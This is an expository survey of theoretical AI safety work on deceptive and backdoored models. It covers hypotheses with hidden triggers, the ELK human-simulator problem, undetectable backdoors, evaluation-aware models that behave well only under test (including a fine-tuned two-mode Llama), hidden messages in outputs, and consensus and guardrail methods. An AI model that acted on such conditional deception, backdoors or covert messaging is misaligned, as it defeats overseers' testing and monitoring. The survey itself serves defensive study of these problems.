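In the 2024 model, the agent only has to avoid disaster. A useful system also has work to do, and its actions change the situations it meets later. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the results to such environments, where some states can never be left and nobody resets the agent after a failure. They illustrate the difficulty with a choice between two unlabelled actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. An agent on its own cannot tell which is which and cannot undo the choice after trying one, but a mentor can show it the right action.

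Regret now compares the total reward the agent collects with what the mentor would have collected from the same starting point. If the agent takes the wrong path in the first step, the reward it loses at every later step therefore counts toward its regret. Many earlier definitions measured only how well the agent did from the state it had reached, so an agent trapped in the bad state counted as a success.

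The proof is a chain of three reductions. The first turns an algorithm that receives the correct action in every round into one that receives it only when it asks. The second adds a rule to ask in unfamiliar states, which turns a good predictor of the mentor's actions into an agent that avoids catastrophe. The third shows that any agent with a sufficiently general guarantee against catastrophe also collects nearly as much reward as the mentor. If its regret in the catastrophe model is at most R, its regret in reward over T steps is at most (T + 1)R. Since R tends to zero as T grows, so does the average reward lost per step relative to the mentor.

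The final theorem states that the regret and the number of questions both grow more slowly than T, even with infinitely many states. Its assumptions are close to those of the 2024 paper. The mentor's policy must belong to a known class, and either the class has finite VC dimension and the states are σ-smooth, or the class has finite Littlestone dimension. The environment's transitions must satisfy local generalization, which means that copying the mentor's action from a nearby state leads to nearly the same distribution of next states as the mentor's action in the current state. The agent must also observe the state fully and be able to compute its distance from earlier queries. The mentor need not be optimal, but the agent is only guaranteed to do about as well as the mentor.

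The bound on questions grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state, so for large n it grows almost as fast as T. With ten dimensions and a million steps, the bound is about 530,000 questions before constant factors, or more than one for every two steps. Plaut and colleagues call their bounds "only barely sublinear" for large n and say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. Their agent starts with no data, and they suggest that an initial set of recorded examples could reduce the number of questions considerably.

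The need for exact distances may be the harder problem. Plaut and colleagues compare this requirement to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody knows how to build. The distances also have to reflect differences in risk. In their example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray usually carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a description that recorded only size would still place the two cases close together, and the agent would treat the second as familiar and not ask. A better description would place them far apart, but the algorithm cannot check whether it has one.

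## Why a hypothesis that agrees on every query is never reported as ambiguous

A KWIK learner outputs ⊥ only when two hypotheses in its version space disagree about the current input. If a deceptive hypothesis has matched the honest one on every input so far, it has contradicted no label and caused no disagreement, so the learner has neither deleted nor reported it. More inputs of the same kind do not change this. The two hypotheses first disagree at the deceptive one's trigger, which is also where it could first do harm.

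### A system with 1,000 situations

Suppose a system will face 1,000 situations in sequence and must answer "yes" or "no" in each. The honest rule h always gives the intended answer. A deceptive rule dⱼ gives the intended answer in every situation except j, its trigger. For example, d₇₀₀ differs from h only in situation 700. The learner uses enumeration.

If the class contains only two rules, h and d₇₀₀, the learner answers the first 699 situations by itself. At situation 700 the rules disagree, so it outputs ⊥ and waits. A human supplies the intended answer, the learner deletes d₇₀₀, and the wrong answer never takes effect. A strong advantage of the method is that nobody needed to know what the trigger was, or even suspect that there was one.

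However, the learner gives no warning before situation 700. Until then, its record is identical to that of a learner that has only h. If the designers stopped comparing the rules at situation 500 and kept only one to save computation, they would have no evidence for choosing h over d₇₀₀.

When the class contains all 1,001 rules, the learner asks about situation 1 because d₁ disagrees with the other thousand rules, and the label removes only d₁. The same happens with d₂ in situation 2, and so on. By the end the learner has asked 1,000 times, the maximum of |H| − 1 that the enumeration bound allows. It has made no mistakes, but it has never generalized to a new situation, because the human has supplied every answer.

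In this example the learner could avoid every question by following the majority, since a thousand rules outvote the first departure and the majority stays right if the learner deletes nothing. In a comment on Michael Cohen's *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021), Christiano describes a version in which following the majority would be catastrophic. There are 1,000 decisions, one correct hypothesis and 999 bad ones. On each of 999 decisions, a different bad hypothesis disagrees with all the others. On the remaining decision, all the bad hypotheses favour the same catastrophic action and only the correct one disagrees. The learner cannot tell when the one hypothesis that disagrees is right, so it has to ask about all 1,000 decisions. Christiano's argument treats the hypotheses as equally plausible. He adds that a better result would have to use the fact that such treacherous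 hypotheses are strange and perhaps few.

If the class contains only d₇₀₀, the learner never asks and gives the wrong answer at 700. The table shows these and some related cases, with the situations arriving in order.

| Case | Rules compared | Questions | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement so far | h, d₇₀₀ (situations 1–699 only) | none | none |
| Disagreement at the trigger | h, d₇₀₀ | 1, at 700 | none |
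| A rival for every situation | h, d₁ to d₁₀₀₀ | 1,000 | none |
| No honest rule, nothing to compare | d₇₀₀ | none | 1, at 700 |
| No honest rule, different triggers | d₃₀₀, d₇₀₀ | 1, at 300 | 1, at 700 |
| Shared error | d₇₀₀ and a rule that departs at both 700 and 800 | 1, at 800 | 1, at 700 |
| Human gives the wrong label at 700 | h, d₇₀₀ | 1, at 700 | 1, at 700 |

With d₃₀₀ and d₇₀₀, the learner asks at 300 and correctly deletes d₃₀₀. But d₃₀₀ was right about 700, so the learner has deleted the only hypothesis that could have exposed d₇₀₀. A learner that kept both hypotheses and asked whenever they disagreed would have asked twice and made no mistakes, even though neither hypothesis is honest. A *consensus rule* acts only when the compared hypotheses agree, and otherwise asks or abstains. Any answer it gives is right if at least one of those hypotheses is right about that input, which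 is a weaker requirement than realizability. An honest hypothesis meets this requirement for every input at once.

This condition fails when the hypotheses share an error. In the table, both rules are wrong at 700, and because the only possible answers are "yes" and "no", they must give the same wrong answer. If there were many possible answers, two wrong hypotheses might give different ones, which would reveal the problem. Adding more hypotheses helps only if they fail on different inputs or in different ways, so adding copies of d₇₀₀ does not make the system safer.

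### When the human's label favours the wrong hypothesis

The proof for enumeration assumes that the label is correct, and the last row of the table drops this assumption. A human might be unable to tell the intended answer from a convincing imitation. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a case in which this would happen systematically.

An AI system controls a vault that protects a diamond. Its predictor takes the current camera footage and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. The system looks for actions whose predicted footage humans would rate highly. Some actions would score well because they tamper with the camera or replace the diamond with a copy, so the footage still shows a diamond after a thief has taken the real one. The predictor must represent the tampering in some form, or it could not have predicted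 the footage. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to train a *reporter*, a component that reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal.

People can label only the cases they understand, so the training data come from simple plans in which any tampering is obvious. Two reporters fit these data perfectly and give the same answers for every simple plan. The *direct translator* translates the predictor's representation of events into human terms, while the *human simulator* reports what a human would believe after watching the footage. When tampering is too subtle for a human to notice, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone and the human simulator answers that it is still there.

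A KWIK learner with both reporters in its version space would detect this disagreement and output ⊥, but the protocol then has a human supply the label. The human watches the footage, sees a diamond and answers "yes", so the learner deletes the direct translator, which was the honest hypothesis. Christiano and colleagues make the same point about ordinary training. If the people who label the data ever make a mistake, training favours the human simulator, because the simulator reproduces the mistake.

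The learner could instead reject any plan on which the reporters disagree, without requesting a label. This would keep the direct translator and prevent the theft. But any single hypothesis could then block any plan, so with a class like the 1,001 rules, the system could not do anything new.

Better labels are another possible remedy. Christiano and colleagues imagine that a person operates the vault, deliberately tampers with it and then labels the result truthfully. Suppose people could think of 100 weaknesses in the camera's software, and the operator exploits one that an observer doesn't think of. The observer finds nothing wrong, so the operator's label contradicts a reporter that imitates the observer. But a reporter that imitates someone who checks all 100 weaknesses fits every label a human operator could produce, and it still fails when a plan uses a method that no human would think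 of. Perfect inference of this kind would take too much computation, so they refine the counterexample to a reporter that does the best inference it can. They also consider having AI assist the human, and conclude that better data are not enough in the worst case. Training would also need some reason to prefer the direct translator to a rival that gives identical answers.

The human simulator is a more serious rival than d₇₀₀ in one respect. Christiano and colleagues set aside reporters with arbitrary exceptions, such as one that answers correctly unless the year is 2022, because they expect realistic regularization (any pressure in training towards simpler models) to eliminate them. An honest rule with an exception added is normally more complex than the honest rule alone. Imitating a human's beliefs needs no such exception, and it might be simpler or faster than translating an alien description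 of the world.

The Alignment Research Center, which published this work, then offered prizes for solutions. Its *ELK prize results* covers 197 proposals and sorts most of them by the counterexample that defeats them. One group of proposals relies on the fact that two different events can produce identical footage. A human simulator must give the same answers for both, but a direct translator can distinguish them, so training could reward reporters whose answers vary more. The counterexample is a human simulator that varies its answers at random among the events a human would consider possible.

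Another possible way to produce the varied set of hypotheses that a consensus rule needs is to show each of many reporters a different random part of the predictor's activations, the numbers its network computes on the way to an answer. Some parts might contain enough information to translate honestly but not enough to imitate a human, so reporters that saw them would have to be direct translators. However, imitation might need far fewer activations than translation. Almost every part large enough for translation would then also be large enough for imitation, and the set might contain no honest reporter.

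A third idea uses a series of nearly identical robberies. In the first, the thief takes one second to put a false picture in front of the camera. In the next, it takes half a second, and so on until the change happens between two frames. A direct translator would give almost the same answers about the last two robberies, but a human simulator would suddenly switch from "stolen" to "safe". Training could penalise such jumps. This requires a measure of how much the world has changed, and the predictor's activations may not provide one. For example, if the predictor stored its model of the world as sentences, inserting the word "not" would change the activations only slightly, even though the new sentence would describe a very different world.

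These worst-case counterexamples rule out a guarantee, but they don't show that a reporter trained in practice would become a human simulator.

### Asking about more inputs

If disagreement appears only at the trigger, the designers might look for the trigger before they release the system. This works in the example, where 1,000 questions cover every possible input. It works less well when there are too many possible inputs to list. Suppose that one input in a million is a trigger, and that the system will receive 100 million inputs in use. *Behavioral red-teaming is unlikely to produce clear, strong evidence*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, suggests that developers could probably test a model on 0.1% as many inputs as it will receive in deployment, which here means 100,000 tests. Testers who choose those inputs at random have about a 10% chance of hitting a trigger,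 and the system will still receive about 100 triggers in use.

Testers can do better than picking inputs at random by searching for ones that produce bad behaviour. But they cannot test an input they cannot produce, such as a record of events that have not yet happened. Redwood Research points out that a capable model might also behave badly only in circumstances too detailed for anyone to fake convincingly.

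*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that even a determined search for inputs on which two classifiers disagree can fail. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank can check the classifier's accuracy on a sample of applications, but such checks miss what it does on rare inputs. A dishonest company could install a *backdoor*, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key make a small change to an application and have the classifier approve it. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, the company can do this to any classifier in such a way that even a bank able to query both the original and the altered version could not feasibly find an input on which they disagree.

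This theorem limits the search for a disagreement, but a learner can still notice one when an input produces it. Suppose the bank did have the original classifier and ran both versions on every application. Testing them in advance would reveal no difference, but when someone submitted a doctored application that the original would reject, the two would disagree, and the bank could refer the application to a person. A KWIK learner benefits in the same way because its environment chooses the inputs. It makes the comparison when the trigger occurs, so it never has to construct the trigger itself.

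The bank has no original version of the classifier, because it hired the company to train it. Goldwasser and colleagues look for ways to neutralise a backdoor without finding it, such as adding random noise to each input before classifying it. Adding noise this way requires knowing roughly how large a change the backdoor needs. Their theorem concerns someone who installs a backdoor deliberately, and it doesn't show that ordinary training would produce a trigger that is equally hard to find.

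### Testing one finished model

An evaluator who tests a finished model before release is like the learner that has only d₇₀₀, with a single hypothesis and no honest one to compare it with. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) states the resulting limit as a theorem. Its definitions, slightly simplified, are as follows.

- A *behavioural alignment test* is a finite procedure that interacts with a model according to a fixed protocol and judges it only by its observable behaviour.
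- A model is *evaluation-aware* if its behaviour depends on information correlated with the conditions of the test. It need not know that a test is taking place. A pattern in how testers word their questions would be enough.
- A hypothesis is *verifiable* under a test if no other hypothesis would produce the same probability distribution over the test's possible results.
- Two hypotheses that would produce the same distribution are *normatively indistinguishable* under that test.

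Santos-Grueiro assumes that the evaluator observes only a finite part of the possible interactions, and that the hypothesis class is rich enough to include models whose behaviour depends on cues about testing. The third assumption is that the class contains two hypotheses that behave identically in every interaction the test can include but differently in some other interaction. The theorem is that no test of this kind can distinguish the two.

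To prove this, let π(a | t, z) be the probability that a model takes action a after the conversation t, given cues z about the test. The probability of a transcript is the product of the probabilities of the evaluator's inputs and the probabilities π(a | t, z) of the model's actions, averaged over the cues that occur under test. The evaluator's probabilities are the same under both hypotheses, and by assumption so are the model's. Every transcript therefore has the same probability under both hypotheses, and every score calculated from transcripts has the same distribution. Any procedure that passes the honest model 95% of the time also passes the deceptive one 95% of the time.

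The theorem is correct, but almost all of its conclusion is already in the assumption that two such hypotheses exist. The proof does not use evaluation awareness. A test that omits situation 700 cannot separate h from d₇₀₀, even though neither rule responds to cues about testing. Evaluation awareness matters because it affects whether a larger test would help. If the trigger is situation 700, testers who keep adding new situations will eventually include it. But if the trigger is the absence of the usual signs of a test, every new test that contains those signs will get the intended answer.

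Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with a simulated agent that has to cross a grid containing lava. Guardrails surround the bridge in all 1,000 test layouts, but in deployment they are present only half the time. A robust agent avoids the lava in either case. A conditional agent takes the safe path when it sees many guardrails and a risky shortcut when it sees few. In 100,000 simulated runs of each kind, the robust agent failed 0.009% of the time under test and the conditional agent 0.008%. In deployment, the robust agent failed 0.024% of the time and the conditional agent 48.4%. The conditional agent has no concept of a test and responds only to guardrails. Santos-Grueiro also describes an agent that needs the guardrails to find its way and has no other goal. It would also pass the test, so a failure in deployment would not by itself prove that a model had been pursuing another goal.

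A bound in the same paper indicates how well testers would have to hide the difference between tests and deployment. Let R be the setting, which is equally likely to be test or deployment, and let Z be everything the model observes. The mutual information I(Z; R) measures how much Z reveals about R, from 0 if it reveals nothing to about 0.69 (in natural units) if it determines R. Let V be the greatest difference between the two settings in the probability of any set of actions. Then V ≤ √(2 I(Z; R)). If tests are indistinguishable from real use, V is zero and the model behaves the same way in both settings, although a finite number of tests could still miss a rare departure. However, the bound allows large differences in behaviour even when Z reveals little about R. With I(Z; R) = 0.005, less than 1% of the maximum, an action could still be 10 percentage points more likely in deployment than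 under test.

### A language model with two modes

To show that a language model can meet the theorem's conditions, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model from Meta, to give one harmless label when told in its opening instructions that it was being evaluated and a different harmless label when told that it was deployed. It gave the right label on every held-out prompt in both conditions. A test that always included the evaluation announcement would have shown only the first behaviour.

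The switch usually failed when Santos-Grueiro reworded the announcements. The model gave the intended label in only 459 of 2,880 cases, and in about two thirds of the 2,880 it gave neither label. It gave the deployment label in only one of the 1,440 cases where the reworded text implied deployment. An evaluator who rephrased the instructions would quickly have seen that something was odd. The experiment shows that such a model can exist, which is all the theorem requires, but it provides little evidence about how hard it would be to find a more capable model's trigger.

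Santos-Grueiro also uses the experiment to answer the objection that training should avoid a conditional rule because an unconditional one is simpler. The fine-tuning needed only a small data set and a standard method, so Santos-Grueiro concludes that a preference for simple models is not enough to exclude conditional ones. The experiment supports a weaker conclusion, because its training data explicitly rewarded the conditional rule and the unconditional rule would have been wrong about half of the conditions. The objection concerns training in which both rules fit the data equally well, as h and d₇₀₀ do before situation 700, which the experiment did not test.

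Santos-Grueiro presents the theorem as a conditional limit rather than a universal impossibility result. The paper does not claim that testing is useless, that good behaviour implies deception or that benchmarks are invalid within the range they cover. If no model in the hypothesis class could respond to context, a test might identify the right hypothesis. A passed test still eliminates every hypothesis that would have failed it, leaving a set of hypotheses that behave alike under that test.

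The more likely a deceptive model is to fail a test, the more reassuring a pass is. Redwood Research expresses this as a *Bayes factor*, the probability of the observed result if the model is not deceptive divided by its probability if it is. If a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its model is deceptive, a clean result with a Bayes factor of 20 would reduce this to about 1%. Redwood argues that a search for bad behaviour might yield a factor of 2, which would reduce it only to about 11%. Even a method with a 90% chance of classifying any model correctly gives a factor of 9. These figures are judgements, not measurements, but they show how a test can be worth running and still fall well short of establishing that a model is safe. By contrast, one clear case of a model working against its developers could be very strong evidence of deception.

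Updates can make a test's results even less informative. *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, a 2026 conference paper, demonstrates language models that pass standard tests of privacy, resistance to misuse and honesty, then become severely misaligned after a single harmless update. It argues theoretically that the problem comes from overparameterization, which means having more adjustable numbers than a model needs to fit its data. Two overparameterized models can give the same answers now but respond differently to the same further training. In the example, the trigger is a change to the rule itself, so even an evaluator who checked all 1,000 situations would have to recheck them after each update.

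Santos-Grueiro suggests also using evidence from inside the model. Two models that give identical answers may compute them differently, and a record of their activations could then distinguish them. The paper does not claim that present methods are good enough for this. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that inspecting a model's internals cannot work in every case. For two simple kinds of network, a dishonest trainer who controls only the random numbers used in training can install a backdoor that no efficient method can detect, even from a full description of the network and its training data. Whether anything similar holds for large language models is an open question.

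### Choosing a model and comparing models

An evaluator has to decide in advance whether a model is honest, and Santos-Grueiro's theorem shows that test results may not settle this. A KWIK learner with h and d₇₀₀ in its version space can instead leave the choice between them open for 699 situations, just as the planar-distance learner could give correct distances with two possible centres remaining. When situation 700 arrives, the learner compares the rules on the trigger itself, including any cues that no tester could have reproduced. Evaluation awareness is then of little use to a deceptive hypothesis, because the learner asks whenever the deceptive output differs from the honest one, and a matching output does no harm.

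The theorem affects how designers can choose which models to compare. Suppose they train ten models and all ten pass every test. A consensus rule would be safe if at least one of the ten were right on each input, and the designers wouldn't need to know which one. But ten models that all depart from correct behavior at situation 700 would produce the same test results as a set that includes an honest model. The designers need a reason other than the test results to believe that the ten won't all be wrong on the same input.

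## Proofs that allow for adversarial hypotheses

Several theorems about comparing models hold however bad the dishonest models are, even if their departures from the intended answer are strategically timed. Each theorem needs an assumption that ensures an honest model is among those compared, and some of these assumptions are much stronger than others.

### Early work on bad predictors

The 2016 agenda listed ambiguity and deception as separate problems, but people close to it were already studying adversarial hypotheses. For further work on ambiguity, the written version of MIRI's 2016 talk cites two notes by Paul Christiano, on red teams and on learning with catastrophes, and a forum post called "Adversarial Bandit Learning with Catastrophes".

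Christiano also posed an open problem about checking a predictor. A powerful algorithm answers 100,000 questions a day by predicting what a human would say, and a human has time to answer only one of them. A day goes well if all 100,000 predictions are acceptable and badly otherwise. Christiano wanted a way to choose the question to check so that few days go badly, even if the predictor's errors are adversarial. One of his examples is a predictor that gives substantial weight to the hypothesis that its observations come from a simulation run by people with their own goals. This hypothesis might make the same predictions as the correct one except in a few situations that the simulators chose for their effect. A human answer in any of those situations would refute it, but nobody knows which situations they are.

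Christiano measures errors in bits. A predictor that gave the right answer probability p loses log₂(1/p) bits. He assumes that some acceptable predictor exists, and that the algorithm's total loss on any series of questions exceeds that predictor's by at most 10 bits. He also assumes that on a bad day the algorithm loses at least one bit more than that predictor over the day's questions. A human who checks one question at random then uncovers, on average, only 1/100,000 of a bit per bad day, so using up all 10 bits could take 1,000,000 bad days.

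Christiano did not think any strategy could guarantee fewer than about 1,000 checks. The predictor might be a mixture of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely models, each with its own single departure, like the rules d₁ to d₁₀₀₀. Each check would then eliminate only one model. A known method achieves about 1,000 checks if the algorithm keeps an explicit list of hypotheses and acceptable ones hold at least a thousandth of the weight. It checks the question on which the hypotheses disagree most.

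A trained neural network provides no such list, and Christiano left this case open. One could use the predictor to find questions it will answer badly, but a large loss does not prove that the predictor is at fault. If people's answers to a question are as unpredictable as a coin toss, even the best possible predictor loses one bit on it. The useful quantity is the gap between the algorithm's loss and the acceptable predictor's loss, and Christiano saw no clear way to estimate it. He also wanted a bound that does not grow with the number of questions, because he hoped to use such predictors on questions that break repeatedly into subquestions, where one bad prediction among exponentially many could spoil the final answer.

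Jessica Taylor's *A scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors* starts with n predictors, one of which is good, while the rest may be "arbitrarily evil". Searching for the most disputed question is dangerous here, because an evil predictor could disagree with the good one about some weird question to make the system ask the human, and the question itself might cause harm. Taylor's system therefore takes questions only as they arise. For each one, it compares the predictors that have scored well so far. If they disagree significantly, it asks the human, outputs the human's answer and updates the scores. Otherwise it outputs their shared prediction.

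A bad predictor can still wait for a particular question to come up, but it cannot make the system ask one of its own design, and questions that come up in normal use are unlikely to be harmful. The predictors may still disagree when the system has no time to wait for a human, so Taylor suggested searching in advance for likely questions on which they would disagree. The search has to be weak, with few candidates and no access to the predictors' internals, because otherwise a bad predictor could again use it to get a carefully designed question to the human. Taylor noted the similarity to KWIK learning and hoped to prove that the system would ask few questions. As in KWIK learning, the approach assumes that the good predictor is present.

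### The grain of truth

The "grain of truth" condition in MIRI's talk, Q(f) ≥ P(f)/k, is a version of the same assumption for probabilities. If it holds, one can write the system's starting distribution Q as a mixture that includes the true distribution P:

Q = (1/k)P + (1 − 1/k)B

B is another probability distribution. The condition restricts B only by ensuring that it never gives a negative probability. The system is therefore like someone who gives weight 1/k to a correct adviser and the remaining weight to another who may be adversarial. The aim is to classify almost as well as a system that knew P from the start. In the example, a system that gives equal weight to h and each of the thousand deceptive rules meets the condition with k = 1,001.

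The constant k can also be expressed in Christiano's bits. Q gives every sequence of labels at least 1/k of the probability that P gives it, so Q's total loss exceeds P's by at most log₂ k bits. For k = 1,024, the bound is 10 bits.

### Imitating a demonstrator who is always available

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) turned these ideas into a complete algorithm with proofs. Its learner, the imitator, tries to act as a human demonstrator would. Earlier theory about imitation assumed that the environment restarts, which undoes the learner's mistakes. In this paper's setting there are no restarts, and both the environment and the demonstrator may behave randomly and respond to everything that has happened so far.

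The imitator starts with a countable set of models of the demonstrator and gives each a prior weight. For example, the set could contain every program that chooses actions within a certain time limit, with more weight on shorter programs. Some of these models may copy the demonstrator perfectly until a harmful action would succeed.

1. It updates the models' weights, using only the actions that the demonstrator chose.
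2. It ranks the models by weight. It keeps a model if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it.
3. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any kept model gives that action, and takes the action with that probability.
4. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the probability left over, the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose.

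Suppose that three models remain and the possible actions are "proceed" and "wait". The models give "proceed" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, so they give "wait" probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. The imitator proceeds with probability 0.3, waits with probability 0.1 and asks with probability 0.6. If every model were certain of its prediction, this would be the KWIK rule. Whenever the models disagreed, each action would get probability 0 from at least one of them, so the imitator would always ask.

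Taking the lowest probability protects the imitator from deceptive models. As long as the true model of the demonstrator is among those the imitator keeps, it never takes an action by itself with a higher probability than the demonstrator would. This holds even if a deceptive model gives a catastrophic action probability 1. A deceptive model can only lower the probabilities of other actions, which makes the imitator ask more often. If θ is the probability of asking, the total probability of any action, counting the times the demonstrator chooses it when asked, is at most (1 + θ) times its probability under the demonstrator alone.

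Cohen and colleagues illustrate the algorithm with a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. Each recommendation specifies four features, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. The agent includes each feature with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, depending on the client, which gives 3¹² (about half a million) possible models. Clients leave if they can tell that the recommendations no longer follow the right probabilities. The simulation ran for 32,768 steps, of which about three in eight called for a recommendation. Over 20 runs with α = 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator asked the agent an average of 487 times, and no client left. At step 1,000 of one run, the models it had kept gave a certain combination of features probabilities between 0.11 and 0.44, so the probability that it chose that combination without asking the agent was 0.11. The class contained the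 true model and no adversarial models, so the example mainly shows that the rule can work with few queries.

Let w be the prior weight of the true model. The imitator keeps this model at every step with probability at least 1 − α/w, which is 99.9% when w = 0.001 and α = 0.000001. The next theorem limits how often the imitator asks. If θ is the probability that it asks at a given step and A is the number of possible actions, the expected sum of θ³ over all steps is at most s = A(24/w + 12)/α³. Because this sum is finite, the probability of asking falls towards zero, although the imitator may never stop asking. The underlying result about prediction limits the sum of the squared disagreement between models on data that the learner sees. The bound here uses a cube because the imitator sees data only when it asks, which adds a factor of θ.

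Small errors can still lead to a very different future, so the main theorem is about whole sequences of events. Let B be any bad event within the first t steps, and let p be its probability if the demonstrator had acted throughout. The probability that B happens under the imitator while the true model remains among those kept is at most

t²s / [ln(t²s/(27p)) − 3 ln ln(1 + (t²s/(27p))^(1/3))]³

Nobody has to specify in advance which events count as bad for the bound to apply. The bound falls to zero as p does, but extremely slowly. With two actions, w = 0.1, α = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, it drops below 1 only when p is smaller than about 10^(−346,000). The theorem is therefore informative about events that the demonstrator would never cause, but almost useless for events that the demonstrator would cause once in a billion runs.

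The inequality for single actions suggests that the method could do much better than this. Any sequence of events is at most as likely under the imitator as under the demonstrator multiplied by the product of 1 + θ over all the steps. If the values of θ over the sequence add up to 5, the product is at most e⁵, or about 148. The general bound is weaker because the limit on asking holds only on average, and a rare disaster could coincide with an unusually long period of asking. The theorem also requires the environment and the demonstrator to respond to an action in the same way whether the imitator or the demonstrator chose it.

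Cohen's announcement, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, presents the result as a limit on what a model that is itself an optimizer could accomplish. The honest model in the comparison is the true model of the demonstrator. It needs a positive prior weight w, and α must be well below w. One objection in MIRI's talk was that a learner cannot contain a correct model of the universe it belongs to. Cohen answers that the imitator needs to model only the demonstrator and can be bigger than the demonstrator. This deals with the objection about size, but the paper concedes that a computational model will never match a real person exactly, and it offers no general way to estimate w, which designers need to set α. There was soon dispute over how many questions the method would need and whether it applies to networks trained by gradient descent.

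### Taking the highest estimate of harm

While Cohen's imitator uses the lowest probability of each action, a guardrail that vets another system's proposed actions can use the highest probability of harm. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) explain the idea in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* with a committee whose members' theories of the world all fit the data equally well. One member's theory is correct, but nobody knows whose. If the committee averages its estimates of harm and the correct member is in a minority, it may approve a dangerous action. But the committee's highest estimate is always at least as high as the correct member's.

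Real theories fit the data to different degrees, so Bengio and colleagues keep only the plausible ones, using the same rule with α as before. Here w is now the prior weight of the true theory. If α is below δw, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability of harm never exceeds the highest estimate among the kept theories, for any action. If w is 1% and δ is 5%, α has to be below 0.0005.

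The proof is short and also gives the figure of 1 − α/w for the imitator. Let W be 1 divided by the current weight of the true theory. If the data come from that theory, W does not increase on average. Bengio and colleagues compare W to the price of a share on which nobody can expect to make money. If the price had more than a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value, an investor could buy at the start, sell at that point and expect a profit. The chance is therefore at most 5%, so the true theory has at least a 95% chance of never falling below a twentieth of its original weight. A theory that started at 1% would then always have at least 0.05%. The theories' weights add up to 1, so a theory with a weight of at least α always passes the rule.

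When observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the true theory's weight tends to 1 and a simpler bound holds. After enough data, the guardrail can use the theory with the highest product of weight and estimated harm, and that theory's estimate will be no lower than the true probability of harm. The proposition does not show how to tell when there is enough data.

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. The average reward from each arm depended on a hidden string of ten bits, so there were 1,024 possible strings, and any reward above a threshold made the machine explode. With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so explosions were rare but the agent earned little reward. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and the machine often exploded. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a guardrail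 that averaged the estimates. If each string has a prior weight of 1/1,024 and δ is 5%, the guarantee requires α to be below about 0.00005, a range in which the agent could do little. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution as an open problem, since some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still predict that harmless actions will cause harm.

The guarantee depends on the true theory having a nonzero prior weight, and on accurate data about harm. Consider two theories about a variable that is supposed to indicate harm. Under the first, it indicates that harm has occurred, and under the second, that instruments have recorded harm. While the instruments work, both theories make the same predictions, so their relative weights stay the same. If an agent tampers with the instruments, the new data will favour the second theory, just as the human's label favoured the human simulator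 in the story of the diamond. However, with a small enough α, the guardrail will very probably keep both theories until that happens. If tampering counts as harmful under the first theory, the guardrail can then block the first attempt without determining which theory is right, because it acts on the more alarming one.

### Consensus among finished models

The Bayesian methods require weights for an enormous number of hypotheses. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, instead compare a small number of finished generative models. They assume that s of the k models are safe, without knowing which, and let the others behave in any way. One of their concerns is hidden messages in images or text. Some methods of hiding messages are provably undetectable from the output alone, but the model that hides the message gives that particular output a much higher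 probability than ordinary models do.

In each round, the algorithm picks one of k models at random, draws an output from it and calculates the probability that each model would have produced that output. It accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these probabilities divided by the average of all k. If it has accepted nothing after R rounds, it abstains. For example, with three models, two of them safe, s is 2. If the models assign an ordinary answer probabilities of 0.02, 0.025 and 0.03, the algorithm accepts it with probability 0.0225/0.025, or 90%. If a malicious model assigns a harmful answer a probability of 0.3 and the other two each assign it one in a million, the algorithm accepts it about once in every 100,000 times it is drawn.

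The probability of drawing and accepting a given output in one round is the average of the s lowest probabilities the models assign to it. This can't be higher than the average for any s models, including the s safe ones. Summing over all unsafe outputs and R rounds shows that the risk of an unsafe output is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. If the safe models each produce something unsafe once in a million times and R is 10, the limit is one in 100,000, whatever the other models do and whatever one counts as unsafe. The same proof works for s = 1, so a single safe model is enough to guarantee a limit of R times its own risk, although a malicious model could then force the algorithm to abstain every time.

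Limiting how often the algorithm abstains requires further assumptions. Kalai and colleagues assume that most of the models are safe and that the safe ones overlap, meaning they give similar probabilities to the same outputs. The overlap of two models is the sum, over all outputs, of the smaller of their two probabilities. With two safe models out of three, an overlap of 0.2 and R rounds, the algorithm abstains with probability at most 0.9^R. This is 35% for 10 rounds and 0.5% for 50, but 50 rounds also allow five times the risk. For long texts from language models, the overlap can be exponentially small even when both models are harmless, because the same thing can be phrased in so many ways. The method is better suited to yes-or-no decisions and narrowly specified answers.

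Kalai and colleagues tried the method on 30 image prompts with three sources, one of which hid a made-up 20-digit card number in its images. Picking a source at random would return a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling never returned one. It abstained on 37% of the prompts with one round and on none with four. The setting was favourable because both safe sources were the same image model, so they overlapped completely. The third source also gave its own images probability 1, which made them easy to tell apart from the safe ones. Even in harder cases, a response can reveal at most log₂(R + 1) bits of a secret, where R is the number of rounds. That is about 2.3 bits for four rounds, although repeated requests can reveal more.

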